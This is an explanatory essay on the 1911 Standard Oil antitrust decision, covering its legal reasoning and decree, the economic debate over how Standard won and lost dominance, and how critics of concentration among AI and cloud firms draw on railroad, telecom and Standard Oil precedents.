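# The 1911 Standard Oil Breakup as a Precedent for Antitrust Against Frontier AI Firms

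## What did the Supreme Court find against Standard Oil, and what did it order?

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870 and built it into a combination of dozens of companies that refined, moved and sold most of the country's oil. On 15 May 1911, the US Supreme Court held that the combination had broken the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, and ordered its dissolution into separately controlled firms. Critics of concentration in AI now cite the case when they call for breaking up or separating the companies that develop AI models, rent out computing power and supply chips. They can use it as binding law, as evidence about remedies or as a political symbol, and its weight differs in each use. All three uses depend on what the Court decided, and that decision was narrower than the case's fame suggests.

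### From the Ohio company to the New Jersey holding company

In 1870, Rockefeller, his brother William and several others combined their three oil-refining partnerships into a corporation, the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, and took shares in proportion to what each had owned. The corporation then bought out competitors in Cleveland and beyond, but it could not hold their shares itself, because Ohio, like most states at the time, forbade one corporation to own stock in another (Lamoreaux 2019, *The Problem of Bigness*).

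Standard's lawyers got round this with a trust. Under an agreement of January 1882, which followed an earlier version of 1879, the owners of forty corporations handed their shares to a board of trustees and received trust certificates in exchange. The trustees voted all the shares. No company owned another, yet one board ran them all as a single business. (Americans soon called any large combination a "trust", whatever its legal form, which is where "antitrust" comes from.)

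The trust agreement came to light in 1888, a year of official inquiries into trusts, according to The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a reprinted chapter by the journalist Ida Tarbell. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, then sued to revoke the Ohio company's charter. Marcus Hanna, the state's Republican boss, warned Watson by letter that the case would hurt his career, but Watson continued. On 2 March 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court held the trust agreement void. It let the company keep its charter and only required it to withdraw from the trust.

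The trustees controlled 84 companies. They moved their shares in 64 of them into the other 20, which they, their families and their associates almost entirely owned. The federal government later called this a sham in its complaint, which Chief Justice Edward White summarized in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911). Ohio began contempt proceedings in 1897. In January 1899 Rockefeller and his associates gave up on Ohio and turned to New Jersey, which had recently loosened its incorporation law. They amended the charter of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey so that it could hold shares in other companies, raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million, and swapped the new stock for the shares the trust had controlled. The combination was now a holding company, a corporation that controls others by owning their stock.

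### The Sherman Act and the suit

Congress had meanwhile passed the Sherman Act in July 1890. Section 1 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce" among the states or with foreign nations. Section 2 makes it an offence to monopolize any part of that commerce, or to attempt or conspire to do so. The original penalty under either section was up to a $5,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Section 4 let the government ask a court to stop the violation. Neither section defines its main terms. Because the Act prohibits monopolizing, the government has to prove that conduct and not just that a company is a monopoly.

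Federal judges at first found the statute hard to apply to a combination organized as a state-chartered corporation, because corporation law belonged to the states. Lamoreaux writes that courts feared undermining state authority if they applied the statute too broadly.

Political opposition to Standard grew faster than legal doctrine developed. Tarbell's articles on the company appeared in the magazine *McClure's* between 1902 and 1904, and the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, which is critical of the lawsuit, credits them with much of the impetus behind the state and federal cases. The articles, which became the book *The History of the Standard Oil Company*, were hard to dismiss because Tarbell could draw on hundreds of pages of sworn testimony by Rockefeller and his colleagues. Yergin's history of the oil industry, *The Prize*, shows how hostile some states had become by then.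 When the Mellon banking family offered Standard its Texas oil business in about 1902, a Standard director refused because Texas kept bringing legal attacks on the company and on Rockefeller personally. Standard also had political allies, and Yergin notes that it had a Republican senator on retainer in 1900, according to a 1990 Los Angeles Times review of the book.

President Theodore Roosevelt believed that the government should control the trusts and need not destroy them, according to Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 5 Overview*, a course guide to Yergin's chapter on the suit. He distinguished good trusts from bad ones, and Lamoreaux finds general agreement at the time that Standard was a bad one and that the government should break it up.

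His administration filed suit on 15 November 1906 in the federal circuit court for eastern Missouri, against seven individuals and 71 companies and partnerships. The complaint ran to 170 pages and divided the alleged conspiracy into three periods, which began in 1870, 1882 and 1899. Its charges were these:

- rebates and other favours from railroads
- control of pipelines, and unfair practices against competing lines
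- contracts with competitors in restraint of trade
- local price cutting, spying on rivals, and sham "independent" companies that Standard secretly ran
- a division of the country into sales districts, so that no Standard company competed with another
- "enormous and unreasonable profits"

An examiner took evidence from June 1907 to March 1909. The record came to 23 volumes and, by the Supreme Court's count, about 12,000 pages. (The Saturday Evening Post's *Doing the Job Congress Wouldn't Do* gives 444 witnesses and 14,500 pages, but it also dates the suit to 1902.) Four circuit judges heard the case in April 1909 and entered a decree for the government on 20 November. They held that the 1899 exchange of shares was an illegal combination under Section 1 and monopolization under Section 2. They used conduct from before 1890 only as evidence of purpose. They dismissed the case against 33 of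 the companies, most of which were natural gas firms or no longer existed. Standard appealed.

### How the Court reasoned

Standard's lawyers had a better argument than the company's reputation suggests. They said the same people had owned all these businesses for decades, so the 1899 transfer changed only the legal form of a single enterprise and did not combine competitors. They also argued that buying a rival's plant restrains nobody, since the seller sells freely, and that a large company is not monopolizing unless it has shut others out by wrongful means.

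White, writing for eight of the nine justices, first interpreted the statute. The government argued that because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers "every" combination in restraint of trade, any combination that restrained interstate trade was illegal. White answered that Congress had listed broad classes of acts without defining restraint of trade, and that the literal reading could eliminate the right to make any business agreement at all. Judges needed a standard, and he took one from the common law, which had come to condemn only *undue* restraints out of fear of the harms people associated with monopoly, especially higher prices. Under this standard, known as the rule of reason, the Act bans only unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts decide case by case which restraints are unreasonable. White applied the same test to Section 2.

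White had to address two railroad cases, from 1897 and 1898, in which the Court had said that the Act covered reasonable restraints as well as unreasonable ones. He maintained that those decisions had themselves rested on reason, and that any language in them to the contrary was "now limited and qualified".

The U.S. Supreme Court first held that bringing so many companies and so much capital under one corporation raised a presumption, absent another explanation, that the owners intended to keep their dominance by excluding others rather than by "normal methods of industrial development". It then found that the defendants' conduct made the presumption conclusive. Chief Justice White pointed to the years before the trust, when skill at organizing had turned into an intent to drive out competitors, and to Standard's reluctance to obey the Ohio judgment. He also cited its conduct after 1899,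 when the combination bought up the means by which others might have competed, absorbed transport and divided the country among its subsidiaries. The same history led him to reject the argument about common ownership, because he considered how the businesses had come into the same hands.

Standard also argued in its defence that it produced very little crude oil. White thought this was irrelevant because whoever controls the refined product also has power over the crude.

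White did not rule on the individual accusations. He wrote that he was using the early history only to discover intent, without weighing the merit of the many charges from that period, and he did not include local price cutting in his list of damning conduct. The case is therefore weak authority on whether any single practice of Standard's was illegal, but much stronger authority that dominance plus a record of exclusion breaks the law. White also did not try to measure harm to consumers. Lamoreaux stresses this point against the later antitrust scholar Robert Bork, who read the rule of reason as a test of such harm. Bork's reading has some support in the opinion, since White dwelt on the fear of high prices in his history of the common law, but in discussing the facts about Standard he addressed the exclusion of rivals and left prices out.

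### Harlan's objection

Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Standard had violated Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act and that the combination had to be dissolved, so some accounts call the decision unanimous. But he dissented at length from the rule of reason.

Harlan objected partly that the Court had exceeded its power by making a change Congress had declined to make. In the railroad cases, the Court had declared that reading "unreasonable" into the Act would be "judicial legislation", and opponents of those rulings had then asked Congress, unsuccessfully, to change the statute. Harlan recalled that people in 1890 had feared that concentrated capital would impose "another kind of slavery". He argued that Congress had responded with a simple prohibition that anyone could understand, and that a test of reasonableness would bring years of litigation over which restraints were "undue".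 He quoted a Senate committee's 1909 prediction that there would be as many standards of reasonableness as there were courts and juries.

He also asked why the Court had raised the subject. If Standard's conduct was illegal whether or not the restraint was reasonable, the Court did not need its long argument for the new rule to decide the case. He seems to have been right, because Standard lost under either reading and the rule affected later defendants. Contemporaries saw this immediately. The New York Times' *Standard Oil Company Must Dissolve in 6 Months* (1911) reported that the decision pleased President William Howard Taft, while Robert La Follette, a progressive senator, called it what the trusts had wanted.

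### What the decree required

The Supreme Court largely affirmed the circuit judges' 1909 order, which survives in full in the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *U.S. v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey*. The order's first four sections contain the findings and list the parent company's shareholdings, and the operative provisions follow.

Section 5 barred the New Jersey company from voting its shares in the subsidiaries or otherwise using those shares to influence them. It also barred the subsidiaries from paying dividends to the parent. These bans made the shares nearly worthless to the parent, but the section allowed it to distribute them "ratably" to its own shareholders, in proportion to each shareholder's stake in the parent.

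Section 6 prohibited any similar combination in future. The defendants could not put the companies back under trustees, issue certificates that bundled shares in potential competitors, or merge potentially competing companies by transferring their property. They also could not make agreements on prices, quantities or transport rates that would have the same effect as the old combination. Section 7 barred the defendants from interstate trade until the dissolution was complete. Section 9 gave them thirty days, and the decree imposed no fines.

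The Supreme Court softened the circuit court's decree. It extended the thirty days to at least six months, which the circuit court then counted from 21 June 1911, with room for extensions. It also dropped the interim trading ban, because a sudden halt in the oil trade by companies of this size might injure the public. White read Section 6 leniently as well. For instance, separate pipeline companies could still agree to run their lines as one continuous route, and the new firms could share the tank cars that one of them owned. Harlan thought this "mischievous", because the Court was telling the former subsidiaries that they could restrain trade together as long as they did not do so unduly.

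Accounts differ on how many companies the breakup produced. Pusey (2026) gives 37, Georgia State University's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. United States (1911)* gives 33, and others say 43. All three numbers can be found in the court papers. The decree names 37 subsidiaries as parties to the combination. Four of them did not appeal, so 33 went to the Supreme Court alongside the parent, making 34 companies in all. The 43 matches the decree's tables of shareholdings, which list 38 companies in which the parent held stock directly and five more that it held through its subsidiary National Transit. Those tables include several gas companies against which the judges had dismissed the case.

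The word "ratably" did more than any count to shape the outcome. Take a shareholder with 25% of the parent, and use the holdings that the decree lists, at face value:

| Subsidiary | Total stock | Parent's holding | The 25% shareholder receives | Resulting stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil Company of New York | $15,000,000 | $15,000,000 | $3,750,000 | 25% |
| Galena-Signal Oil Company | $10,000,000 | $7,079,500 | $1,769,875 | 17.7% |
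| Waters-Pierce Oil Company | $400,000 | $274,700 | $68,675 | 17.2% |

A shareholder with a quarter of the parent received a quarter of its holding in each subsidiary. That came to less than a quarter of Galena-Signal and Waters-Pierce, which also had outside shareholders. The parent owned all of Standard Oil of New York, so this shareholder, like every other, kept the same stake in it but now held it directly. The new companies were independent on paper, each with its own shares and votes, but the parent's shareholders cast those votes, and the decree did not require them to sell. Rockefeller himself received shares in the new companies (Patel, *Notes*, on Yergin's book).

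## How had Standard Oil won its monopoly, and did the breakup work?

The decree split up the company and left the shareholders as they were. Whether that was a sensible cure depends on how Standard had become so large, and scholars still disagree about it. Lamoreaux puts Standard's share of the US petroleum industry at about 4% at the start of the 1870s and 90% by the end. (One of its executives testified that it already had 10% of refining in 1870, so the starting figure is uncertain.)

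Over the same decade refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10, much faster than prices in general, and then stayed roughly flat in real terms into the next century. This is the best evidence in Standard's favour, but the company probably deserves only part of the credit. People at the time attributed the fall to growing supplies of crude. The federal Bureau of Corporations, which investigated the industry in 1907, found that the margin between crude and refined prices shrank most between 1866 and 1872, before Standard had any influence over it (Scherer 2011, *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator*). Still, the margin fell by about another half during the 1870s, according to figures Lamoreaux takes from the economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein.

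### Did Standard ruin its rivals by selling below cost?

In Tarbell's account, Standard charged high prices where it had no competition. Where an independent appeared, Standard sold at a loss until the independent gave up, then raised the price again, a practice economists call predatory pricing. *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* (Leslie 2012) repeats one of Tarbell's examples, in which a Pennsylvania refiner began shipping oil to South Bend, Washington, and Standard's agents warned local dealers that they would not let another carload in unless it sold at half its cost.

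In *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), McGee argued that pricing below cost to drive out rivals made little economic sense. If Standard had 75% of a market and the same costs as its rivals, it would have to serve everyone who wanted oil at the low price to keep the price there. It would therefore sell at least three times as much as all its rivals together and lose about three times as much. The rivals could shut down and reopen when the price recovered. Even if they went bankrupt, someone else could buy and run their refineries. Buying the rivals at the outset would be cheaper, because the monopoly profits would begin at once and Standard could share them with the sellers. McGee added that predation cannot explain how a company first gets the monopoly profits that are supposed to pay for the price war.

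McGee then went through the trial record for testimony on every refinery Standard was known to have bought. The government counted 123. Many of the sellers did well. David Reighard built three refineries and sold all of them to Standard. The last two had cost him between $200,000 and $250,000 each, and he received $50,000 in cash for them plus trust certificates with a face value of $1,224,800. He testified that the premium matched what he could have earned in 15 or 20 years. The nearest case to predation McGee found among the refiners was a price war in Colorado in the early 1890s, after which the Rocky Mountain Oil Company stopped refining. But shareholders in Standard's local suppliers had set up that company, and McGee thought they were cheating on a cartel. He concluded that Standard had not used predatory pricing to force out any rival refiner.

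In 1986 the US Supreme Court cited McGee in *Matsushita v. Zenith* for the view that predatory pricing is rarely tried and even more rarely successful. Lower courts have since thrown out most predatory pricing claims before trial.

Leslie replies that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, the only way to show that the company did not sell below cost. When a former employee described a price war and a current employee denied it, McGee treated the matter as settled in Standard's favour. In Youngstown, the man who ran sham independent sellers for Standard testified that he thought they lost money, but McGee dismissed this case because the target survived.

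Leslie also had newer evidence from the economists James Dalton and Louis Esposito, who reread the same trial record and found several cases of sales below cost. One Standard salesman in the Midwest cut his price from 12 cents a gallon to 5 when freight alone cost 2 cents. The Bureau of Corporations found that in 1896 Standard's St. Louis affiliate went from a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon to a loss of 1.3 cents while attacking new competitors. In Boston, a price war with a company called Cornplanter ended in an agreement to share the market, and the price rose from 6.5 to 10 cents within days. McGee took the agreement as evidence against predation, but a company can also use a price war to force a rival into a cartel.

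Leslie writes that the Supreme Court held in 1911 that Standard had engaged in predatory pricing, but the words he quotes come from White's summary of the government's charges. His argument is still the stronger one on the facts, and it seems likely that Standard sometimes sold below cost. But this evidence does not explain the original monopoly, because the St. Louis case dates from 1896 and another in Minnesota from 1903 and 1904, long after Standard had reached 90%. Price wars may have helped Standard keep its position, but something else must have produced it.

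### Rebates, drawbacks and the South Improvement Company

Granitz and Klein argue, and Lamoreaux accepts, that the railroads made Standard dominant because they needed someone to police their cartel. Refining was competitive around 1870. Plants were cheap to build, new firms kept entering, and Standard was already larger than it needed to be for efficiency. The refiners tried to fix prices and failed. The railroads that carried their oil had the same trouble, since any of them could cut its rates to win more traffic.

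The railroads responded with the South Improvement Company, an association of leading refiners in Cleveland, Pittsburgh and other centers. The members would divide their shipments among the railroads in agreed proportions, so no railroad would gain by cutting its rates. In return, each member would get a rebate on its own freight charges and a drawback, a payment taken from the freight charges its competitors paid.

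Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, illustrates the terms with a nominal rate of $2.00 a barrel, a rebate of 50 cents and a drawback of the same amount. If a member and an independent refiner each ship 1,000 barrels, the result is as follows:

| | Member | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Freight at $2.00 a barrel | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Rebate on its own oil | −$500 | none |
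| Drawback on the other's oil | −$500 | none |
| Net cost | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Net cost per barrel | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Under the drawback, the stranger of the two payments, the member received 50 cents for every barrel the independent shipped. If the independent doubled its shipments to 2,000 barrels, the member's cost would fall to 50 cents a barrel. The independent could not close this gap by growing or by refining more cheaply.

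The refiners and railroads settled the terms in late 1871 and signed the contract on 18 January 1872, but oil producers revolted and the scheme collapsed that March before taking effect. By then Rockefeller had already used it to buy out competitors. According to the Supreme Court, Standard bought all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries in 1871 and 1872. Granitz and Klein point out that a firm outside a cartel normally does well because it can undersell the members. The Cleveland refiners instead sold out at prices they thought too low, which makes sense if they expected to pay far more for freight than Standard.

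Standard's lawyers replied that no oil had ever moved under the contract and that some of the purchases came before the signing. Crane finds this defence weak because the threat was enough, word of it had spread before the signing, and Rockefeller himself cited the coming rebates and drawbacks when he urged his rivals to sell. McGee accepted Rockefeller's description of the Cleveland purchases as a friendly merger of neighbours in an overbuilt industry. But he left rebates out of his study, so his finding that Standard grew by buying its rivals is compatible with Granitz and Klein's account of why those rivals sold.

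Once it controlled refining in Cleveland, Standard secretly merged with the scheme's participants in other cities. It was now large enough to demand that the railroads keep paying rebates, which it used to acquire most of the remaining independents. In a 2012 article subtitled "Dominance Against Competing Cartels", the legal scholar George Priest criticized Granitz and Klein and offered a somewhat different explanation. Lamoreaux considers Priest's evidence consistent with Granitz and Klein's.

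Standard certainly received some drawbacks, which were payments from railroads out of its rivals' freight charges. Werden's *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles for Section 2* cites an 1887 federal case in which a railroad charged a small refiner 250% more than Standard and paid Standard the whole difference.

### Had Standard earned its discounts?

Standard's defenders say that railroads gave it rebates because it cost them less to serve. If so, the rebates were ordinary volume discounts, and much of the case for the breakup disappears. Crane tested this claim and found some truth in it. Managers of the Lake Shore railroad said that sixty cars of oil a day would let them run trains carrying only oil, cutting the round trip from Cleveland to New York from thirty days to ten and the necessary investment from $900,000 to $300,000. Standard also supplied tank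 cars, did its own loading and sometimes took on the risk of fire.

But Crane objects that nobody has shown the discounts were proportional to these savings. Standard's own lawyers did not try to show it, and argued instead that everyone got rebates. Standard also could not fill sixty cars a day by itself, so it made up the number with oil from other Cleveland refiners. Granitz and Klein add that if Standard's advantage had come from lower costs alone, Rockefeller would not have needed to stop the railroads from offering discounts to independents.

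The economists Michael Reksulak and William Shughart have defended even the drawbacks. They suggest that Standard's volume lowered the railroads' average costs for everyone and that the drawbacks gave Standard a share of the gain. Crane's best evidence against this is Standard's contract with the New York Central railroad, which paid Standard for storing independents' oil in its terminals. The railroad paid 18 cents a barrel for handling, which looks like a normal fee. It also paid 10% of the freight rate, an amount that depended on how far the oil travelled rather than how long it was stored. The contract based the 10% on Standard's nominal rate, so the railroad owed Standard the same amount even if it secretly gave an independent a discount, which would have discouraged such discounts.

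Crane concludes that efficiency justified part of the payments and that the rest needs another, "likely nefarious", explanation. He calls his review fairly casual, and the surviving evidence may not allow a firmer answer. The dispute also matters for predatory pricing, because if the drawbacks count as a legitimate reduction in Standard's costs, most of the sales its critics attacked were probably not below cost.

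Of the explanations on offer, the railroad account fits the timing best, because it covers the decade in which Standard's share actually rose.

### Standard was already losing ground

By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the monopoly had been shrinking for a decade. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, gives these figures for Standard's share:

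| | 1899 | 1906–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Refining capacity | 82% | 64% (in 1911) |
| Kerosene | 85% | 75% |
| Gasoline | 85% | 66% |
| Fuel oil | 85% | 31% |

Standard's dominance weakened mainly because of new oil fields. Fields in Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Louisiana and California produced 7% of US crude in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909. Standard had controlled the older fields through its pipelines, but the new ones were too large to control that way. The Gulf fields were also close to the sea, so companies such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company could build their own pipelines. Crandall concludes that competition had made the case moot before the Court decided it.

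This may give the law too little credit. The historian Joseph Pratt argues that Texas antitrust law kept Standard from extending its power to the Gulf. Crandall sets this aside because his subject is federal enforcement, and he adds that Texas law could not explain what happened in other states. But Standard turned down the Mellons' Texas business because of the state's lawsuits, which gives Pratt's argument some support. If Pratt is right, the new competition resulted partly from antitrust law, though not from the 1911 decree.

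### Output, prices and shares after 1911

Crandall, who had consulted for Microsoft while it fought its own breakup, used annual data for 1889 to 1917 to test whether the dissolution affected US crude production and the real price of crude. He controlled for national income, electricity production and time trends, and estimated how much production and price shifted from 1912 onward. Production was about 11.5 million barrels a year lower than these factors predicted, and the price about 50 cents a barrel higher in 1958 dollars, but neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. Crandall concludes from this that the breakup had, at best, no effect.

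The test is weak, however. It covers only six years after the breakup, about half of them during the First World War. It also measures crude oil, although Standard's power was in refining, because Crandall could not find annual gasoline and kerosene prices for the whole period. The prices that do exist are hard to interpret. Gasoline nearly doubled from 13.4 cents a gallon in 1909 to 26 cents in 1917, but the rise came from rapid growth in the number of cars and higher wartime exports rather than from the breakup.

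The former Standard companies together accounted for about 50% of refining in 1920. Their combined share had fallen by 2.0% a year before 1911 and fell by 2.7% a year afterward. Their combined share is weak evidence of whether they competed with one another, which was the purpose of separating them. Crandall doubts that they competed soon after the breakup. The decree created ten refining companies, but they were far apart and had the same shareholders. Each kept whatever it happened to own, so Standard of California had pipelines and a sales network while Standard of Kansas had neither.

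Investors were not much worried. Crandall compared the return on Standard's shares with what movements in the wider stock market would have predicted:

| Event | Excess return that month | Cumulative excess return |
|---|---|---|
| Government sues, November 1906 | −10.9% | −5.8% over six months |
| Circuit court decree, November 1909 | −3.8% | +1.6% over six months |
| Supreme Court decision, May 1911 | −2.0% | −4.1% over four months |

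The cumulative losses come to about 8%, and the new companies' shares then rose sharply in 1912. An earlier study by the economist Malcolm Burns found that the recovery was larger than the original fall in 1906. Burns thought investors had realized that the decree was mild. Crandall suggests that there may have been little market power left to lose where the industry was growing. Investors may also have expected the separate companies to be better run. Share prices aren't enough to establish which explanation is right, and they measure gains to owners, not customers.

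### Did the breakup free Standard's engineers?

Scherer makes the best case that the dissolution did some good. He counted petroleum refining patents in five-year periods from 1850 to 1929 and found that they grew fastest before 1870, stagnated while Standard dominated the industry, and rose again after the breakup. Between 1875 and 1899, Standard's companies received at most 12% of the 443 refining patents. The process its lawyers praised most in court was a way to remove sulphur from Ohio crude, but even that was developed by Herman Frasch, a chemist, while he was running his own company in Canada. Standard bought the patent and spent about $200,000 perfecting the method. But the later rise in patents coincided with the spread of the car, which gave refiners a strong reason to invent with or without a breakup.

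Yergin's *The Prize* gives a more specific example, which Scherer repeats. Simple distillation turned only about 20% of a barrel of crude into gasoline. In 1909 William Burton, a chemist and a vice president of Standard Oil of Indiana, began work with his colleagues on "cracking" heavier oil into gasoline under heat and pressure, which yielded about another 20%. Burton asked headquarters in New York for $1 million to build full-scale equipment. The directors refused, and one of them reportedly said that Burton wanted to blow Indiana into Lake Michigan. Standard Oil of Indiana went ahead once the breakup made it independent. By 1919 cracking supplied 16% of US gasoline, according to the course chapter *Burton, Houdry, and Oil Refining* (2002).

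The premise is plausible. In The Observatory's *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*, another reprinted chapter, Tarbell describes a headquarters that controlled each plant "with absolute precision" and says the refineries were "not free agents". The dates mostly fit as well. The dissolution deadline fell in December 1911, Burton filed his patent on 3 July 1912, and the first stills started up in January 1913.

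The breakup probably brought cracking forward, but by an unknown amount. Heitmann (2023), in *Burton Refines Petroleum with Thermal Cracking*, attributes more than a year of delay partly to reluctant managers and partly to Standard's antitrust troubles, so the lawsuit may have helped cause the delay that the breakup ended. According to PetroWiki's *Burton process*, Indiana Standard approved $709,000 for 120 stills in 1911, just as the Court ordered the dissolution. A wiki is not strong evidence, and Heitmann says construction of the first sixty stills began in 1912. But if the 1911 date is right, Indiana may have committed itself before it was formally independent. None of these accounts dates New York's refusal, so it is hard to say how long the directors would have kept refusing as demand for gasoline grew.

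The history of cracking also suggests when the successors became rivals. Standard of New Jersey's engineers soon developed their own process, and competing methods were emerging by about 1920. Patent lawsuits followed until the major refiners agreed in 1931 to share their processes.

Some of the successor companies later merged. Standard of New York acquired Vacuum Oil, another former Standard company, in the early 1930s and became Mobil. Standard of New Jersey became Exxon, which merged with Mobil to form ExxonMobil. Indiana Standard became Amoco and is now part of BP.

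### What the studies cannot measure

Nobody can observe how the American oil industry would have developed if Standard had stayed whole after 1911, and Crandall notes that scholars have not tried to model it. He relies instead on the trend before the breakup, but Standard was already facing antitrust suits in that period. States filed at least 20 between 1904 and 1906, and the federal suit followed. If the threat of prosecution made Standard more cautious about crushing or buying the new companies, Crandall's method would count that effect of enforcement as part of the existing trend. The decree also barred the defendants from recombining, and nobody can know what mergers they would otherwise have attempted.

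Defenders of the breakup can also reply that prices were never the main point. Lamoreaux argues that the public feared Standard's treatment of competitors and the political influence that its wealth could buy, at a time when oil was getting cheaper. The fear of political influence was well founded, since Standard gave $250,000 to Marcus Hanna's fund to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. If prices were not the main point, a study of crude prices cannot show that the breakup failed. To show that it succeeded, defenders would still need evidence that Standard's shareholders, who were at least as rich as before, had less influence over politicians after 1911.

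## How do critics of concentration in AI use the case?

The leading critics of concentration in AI rarely compare AI companies to Standard Oil, though several mentioned it when writing about Amazon, Facebook or internet providers. Their arguments about AI draw mostly on railroads, telephone networks and electricity, where the law required owners of essential services to open them to others or not compete with their customers.

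The direct comparison appears in less formal writing. *The AI Monopoly*, an explainer on a personal website, uses Standard as a contrast, because no single company owns AI the way Standard once owned refining. A blog post, *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026), compares the large technology platforms to Standard but doubts the remedy, arguing that Rockefeller grew richer and several successors "immediately reconsolidated". Rockefeller did grow richer, but the best-known mergers among the successors came two or more decades later.

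### Tim Wu

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised President Biden on competition, is a leading member of the antimonopoly school, which holds that antitrust should curb private power as well as high prices. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), he retells the Standard Oil story to revive the breakup as an ordinary remedy. He draws the legal lesson that a monopoly with a record of exclusion and abuse deserves dissolution, which is close to what Chief Justice White held. He also draws a political lesson from Roosevelt's decision to sue. Roosevelt had secretly asked Standard's leaders whether they would accept federal oversight. They refused, and according to Wu, Roosevelt went to court to show that elected government was stronger than any company.

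Wu's economic lesson is weaker. He writes that Standard's total value doubled within a year of the breakup and rose fivefold within several years, and concludes that the breakup helped the oil industry expand. But shareholders' gains do not show that the new companies competed, and demand for gasoline was rising fast anyway. In 2018, Wu drew his modern examples from the internet. He compared Standard's railroad rates to the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and suggested undoing Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

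By 2025 Wu was also writing about AI, with different precedents. According to a review in the Washington Monthly (2025), *The Age of Extraction* argues that platforms such as Google and Amazon have become essential infrastructure and use that position to take more and more from smaller businesses. Another reviewer, Kim (2026), reports that Wu considers whether AI will weaken these platforms or entrench them, perhaps by making users emotionally reliant on them. His remedies include antitrust enforcement, neutrality rules and the separation of businesses. He relies on the breakup of AT&T's telephone monopoly and on IBM's 1969 decision, under antitrust pressure, to sell software separately from its computers.

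Eby (2026), in *Is Antitrust Enough?*, doubts that these precedents transfer. AT&T owned the only wires into people's homes, whereas anyone with the code can copy software endlessly. This objection is weaker for chips and data centers, which are physical and scarce. Eby also points out that only other giants could have afforded Google's Chrome browser if a court had forced a sale. The 1911 decree avoided that difficulty by distributing shares to existing stockholders, which required no buyer.

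Wu went further in an interview on Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025). He compared today's platforms to railroads that levy a private tax on the economy, and said he was increasingly persuaded that the answer was utility law or common carriage, a legal duty to serve all customers on non-discriminatory terms. He still worried that regulators would have to set prices and that regulation would make a monopoly untouchable. He thought the Google search case mattered most for whether it would protect AI-based search from domination by Google's Gemini models. He also said that without antitrust scrutiny somebody would try to buy OpenAI. Wu's aim here is to protect AI developers from older monopolies rather than to break up the developers.

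### Lina Khan and the FTC's study of AI partnerships

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to January 2025, became known for her 2017 article *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*. The article criticizes Amazon and cites Standard Oil as part of the history behind early laws against predatory pricing. Her 2019 article *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* uses the railroads as an early example of structural separation, a rule that bars the owner of an essential input from competing with the businesses that depend on it.

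Khan applied similar reasoning to AI in a New York Times essay of May 2023, without mentioning Standard Oil. She warned that a handful of companies controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that AI start-ups needed, and could use this control to exclude rivals or discriminate against them.

In January 2024 her agency ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later as the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff collected these publicly reported investments:

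| Cloud company | AI developer | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13.75 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | $2.55 billion |

All three cloud companies also build AI models of their own. The staff found the following terms, though not every deal contained all of them:

- The cloud company receives equity and a share of the developer's revenue.
- It gets some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity, in some cases through board seats.
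- The developer must spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending".
- The developer gets discounted computing power, and the cloud company gets intellectual property and data on the developer's performance and finances. The two may also share engineers and training data and design chips together.
- Each side can use the deal to expand its products, for instance by building the developer's models into the cloud company's software.

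The staff named several risks. Cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing power, and the deals might make AI engineers harder to hire. Contracts and technical barriers could make it hard for a developer to switch cloud companies. Cloud companies could also use what they learn about their partners to build competing products.

The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and they described possible effects without measuring any harm. The companies' evidence covered only the period up to September 2024. Khan was a little firmer in the FTC's press release, where she said such partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

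Khan wrote another New York Times essay in February 2025, after she had left office and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model. She argued that the United States should promote competition at home instead of protecting its technology giants. Her argument resembles Scherer's defence of the 1911 breakup, which was that independent companies pursue ideas a monopolist would turn down.

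### The Open Markets Institute's proposals and others like them

The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly research group in Washington, has turned the infrastructure argument into detailed proposals. In a 2023 report, *AI in the Public Interest*, and a 2024 report with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, it urged governments to use competition policy against concentration in AI. Its most specific plan came in May 2025 with the Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, which has three parts:

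- **Utility-style regulation.** A dedicated regulator would audit and stress-test cloud providers. Providers would have to make their systems work with competitors' systems, let customers move their data, and serve everyone on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms.
- **Structural separation.** The dominant technology companies would have to divest their cloud businesses, which would then run as independent companies.
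- **Public investment and procurement.** Governments would move their own purchases away from the three largest providers. They would also fund public computing for sensitive data and for users the market serves badly, such as researchers and non-profits.

The Open Markets Institute says it took its models from electricity, telecommunications and railways, and it did not mention Standard Oil when it presented the plan. It later adapted the plan for Europe. In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, the institute would accept functional separation instead of a full split, under which the cloud business would keep its owner but operate apart from the rest of the company. The institute's newest worry is personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Colville (2026) warns in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that one or a few companies could dominate these agents.

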